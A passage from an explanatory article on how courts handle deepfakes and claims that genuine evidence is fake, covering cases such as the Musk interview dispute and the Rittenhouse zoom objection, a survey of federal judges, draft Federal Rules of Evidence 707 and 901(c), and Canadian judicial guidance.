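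The slip matters because the dismissal depended on a finding that the plaintiffs had submitted false evidence *intentionally*. Comparing the videos with exhibit 36 shows that the videos were false but not who knew it, and the old phone was the judge's most specific reason for not blaming Haas. The judge's conclusion still looks right. Haas might conceivably have sent a fake testimonial, but she would be an unlikely source for the man in the doorbell picture and the doctored chats as well, whereas the person who filed the exhibits was connected to all of them.

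### Calling genuine evidence fake

Mumler was probably a fraud, but he went free at his hearing because showing that a photograph could be faked does not prove that it was. The same rule protects honest people when somebody dismisses a genuine recording as a fake, as Lee Harvey Oswald tried to do with the backyard photographs long before anyone could blame AI.

In a well-known recent case, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that a recording of Elon Musk was genuine. The family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot switched on, had sued the company in California. They wanted to use a filmed 2016 interview in which Musk praised the safety of Tesla's self-driving features. The lawyers argued that Musk, like many famous people, was a frequent target of deepfakes, but they offered no sign that anyone had altered this interview, which he gave on stage in front of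 an audience. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public. She proposed to make Musk answer questions about the statements under oath.

This is a clear example of the liar's dividend. The lawyers could benefit just by making the family spend time and money proving that the interview was real, even if nobody believed it was fake.

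Some judges have put that burden on the wrong side. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three men during unrest in Wisconsin, the prosecutor wanted to zoom in on a video that was already in evidence, using an iPad. According to Mitchell's article in a Berkeley law journal, the defence objected that Apple's zoom used AI to manipulate the picture. The judge told the prosecution to produce an expert who could say that it didn't, and the prosecution had none ready. The objection had some basis, because enlarging software does add pixels that were not in the original, but the defence had not identified anything wrong in the enlarged picture.

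Other courts have been firmer. In *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal that Furman describes, the defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone could fake a text message. The appeal court agreed that the trial judge was right to forbid it, because nothing connected the demonstration to Peterson's own case. A court today would probably raise the same objection to Barnum's portrait with Lincoln.

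In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The judge set aside the judgment the defence had won. This is a strong deterrent to baseless claims of fakery, but it works only if someone objects and the judge is willing to undo a whole trial.

Most federal judges say they would want some evidence before taking seriously a claim that a recording is a deepfake. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in early 2026, and 931 replied, or 45 per cent of those asked. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that only 15 had ever dealt with such a claim. Of 914 who had not, 82 per cent would require the person making the claim to provide some evidence first.

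Of the 679 respondents who described what they would want, 42 per cent asked for a small amount of evidence, such as a sworn statement or a technical oddity. Another 35 per cent would accept a reasonable argument, and only 3 per cent would insist on an expert. Some mentioned faults inside the recording. Others mentioned facts outside it, for example that the man in the picture has never been to the place it shows. Outside facts will stay useful for longer, because better generators will remove the faults but can't change where the man has been.

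Requiring a party to show some evidence of fakery before a court holds an inquiry can leave some fakes undetected, as an invented example shows. Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, of which 10 are fakes. If anyone can demand an inquiry without evidence, the other side might challenge all 10 fakes and also 300 genuine recordings that happen to be damaging. The courts would hold 310 inquiries to find 10 fakes. Now suppose the requirement stops nine in ten of the baseless challenges, but also 4 of the 10 justified ones, because the victim of a skilful fake has no evidence to show. The courts would hold 36 inquiries and find 6 fakes, and the other 4 would go untested. That seems reasonable for a parking dispute but much less so for a murder trial.

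### Two draft rules for federal courts

Furman's committee has spent three years considering whether to write rules for AI evidence, and by December 2026 it had adopted none. It has two drafts, which deal with quite different problems.

| | Draft Rule 707 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Output that everyone agrees came from AI, offered without an expert | An item that one side says generative AI fabricated, wholly or partly |
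| Example | A face-recognition match | A video of a witness |
| Who goes first | The side offering the output | The side alleging the fake |
| What they must show | That the output is reliable, as an expert's opinion must be | Enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, after which the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic |

Rule 707 would not have stopped the Mendones videos, because nobody presented them to the court as the work of AI. Legal Futures reports that Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, also doubted that the rule would have helped, but his stated reason was that the plaintiffs had no lawyer. For photographs, the rule would matter when a lawyer offers evidence that a picture is fake. A lawyer who wanted to show the jury a printed score from an AI detector would have to establish that the detector was reliable on pictures like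 the one in dispute, which would often be hard because detectors perform poorly on small edits.

The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many critics disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought the existing rule on experts was sufficient. One witness searched the case law in January and found no example of anyone offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026).

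On the other side, Furman reports, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence without an expert was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin also sees a gap. In his example, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. These positions are less opposed than they seem, because the witness who found no cases had looked only for generative AI, and face recognition is an older kind.

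In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft, which now refers to artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert, and makes the side offering the output give notice. It then decided not to send the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would need more than three years to take effect.

### How the deepfake rule would work

Rule 901(c) is even further from adoption, since it is only a working draft. Its first step would turn the majority view in the judges' survey into a rule, so a party could not get an inquiry just by calling an item a deepfake. The second step is a bigger change, because once the challenger had produced enough evidence, the side offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is probably authentic, instead of meeting the usual low standard.

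The committee's draft note adds that a witness who knows the scene will not ordinarily be enough at that point, because such a person may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real photograph. This departs from the practice Mnookin describes, in which a photograph needed only an honest witness. The change is sensible, because someone who remembers a street can easily swear that a generated picture of it is accurate.

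Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the eight facts include odd or missing metadata, inconsistent times, a missing original file, gaps in who held the item, the other side's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording.

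The Mendones exhibits would meet most of the items on this list, but some of them are weak alone. Messaging services routinely strip metadata from genuine photographs, and many people no longer have the original file. A judge who accepted missing metadata by itself would let almost anyone pass the first step. Contradiction by an independent record is the best item, and it exposed the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

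Brinsa worries more about who can meet the second step. If a recording can't be authenticated on its own, the side with the best records of its history will win, and those records often belong to a company. A police force or a large firm can produce upload logs and a custodian to explain them. A tenant who filmed a leak and then changed phones may have only the clip and her testimony. Under the draft, she need only show that the clip is "more likely than not" authentic, so a few other pictures or a neighbour's account might be enough, but the landlord can still impose that burden on her by pointing to one plausible anomaly.

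The draft's limits would also cause trouble with partly false pictures, because it covers only items that generative AI has fabricated in whole or in part. The man in the doorbell picture might have been added with ordinary photo-editing software, and a defendant who could prove that the picture was stitched together, but not that AI was used, might not get the tougher test. The police photograph from Westbrook, Maine, would arguably be covered because an AI tool had changed the labels, even though the drugs were real. The police could have met the second step by producing the original.

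### Whether the deepfake rule is needed

The case for waiting is that few judges have faced these disputes. Only 15 of 931 had, under 2 per cent, and even that may be an overstatement. Esquire Solutions reports that researchers traced four of the disputes and found that one was about a zoomed-in clip, as at the Rittenhouse trial. In another, the court rejected the expert's report because it was late and never ruled on the video. Only 5 of the 15 judges with experience wanted new rules, against 55 per cent of the rest. That gap is suggestive, but fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion. Bellin also thinks that the present rules can deter and detect forgeries, including AI ones.

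The survey counted challenges, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. In a Texas case, for example, a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual material, and they obtained an indictment against an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without saying why, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

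The Texas case is a reason for concern, but it is weaker support for Rule 901(c), which would not have prevented the indictment because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply before a grand jury. The rule also wouldn't apply in state courts, which heard the Mendones case and handle most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images.

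The better argument for a rule is that the people judging authenticity are not good at it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper pointing out that the present system assumes judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least know when they can't. Experiments on the public give little support to that assumption. Kolakowski did identify fakes, but they were crude and there was a genuine-looking video to compare them with.

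At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on watermarks or signed records, as Brinsa notes, so they know the subject but have some reason to favour labels over detection. If they are right, 901(c) is useful mainly because it shifts the argument from how a picture looks to where it came from.

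The committee plans to refine the draft and hold it in reserve, ready to propose quickly if cases become more common. Given how long 707 would take, even a quick proposal could be slow to become a rule. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October meeting as a chance to ask whether either rule is necessary. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has reported that officials are moving towards shelving the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

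### Canada's guidance for judges

Canada has so far relied on guidance instead of new rules. The Canadian Judicial Council has published advice on applying existing evidence law to digital material that AI may have generated or altered. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, this guidance isn't binding and creates no new law. Judges are advised to use the methods they already have, such as proof of who held the file, cross-examination, and the freedom to admit an item but give it little weight.

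The guidance treats the liar's dividend as a danger equal to fakery. It says judges should not accept that a recording is synthetic merely because the technology exists, but should not dismiss the claim without considering it either. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court agreed that deepfakes were real and improving but rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them.

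This approach avoids the American difficulty of defining AI, and judges could use it immediately, but it has no equivalent of the second step in 901(c). Canada's Evidence Act sets a low bar for electronic documents, much like Rule 901, and a serious challenge to a document's authenticity doesn't automatically raise that bar. According to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more false claims that evidence is a deepfake.

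*Medow* was also a fairly easy test. The Ontario Court of Justice sits without juries, so the same judge heard the baseless claim and decided the case, and could disregard the claim. Body-camera footage is usually backed by an officer who was there and a system that logs each file. But the police run that system, so a defendant facing doctored footage would depend on police logs to reveal the tampering.
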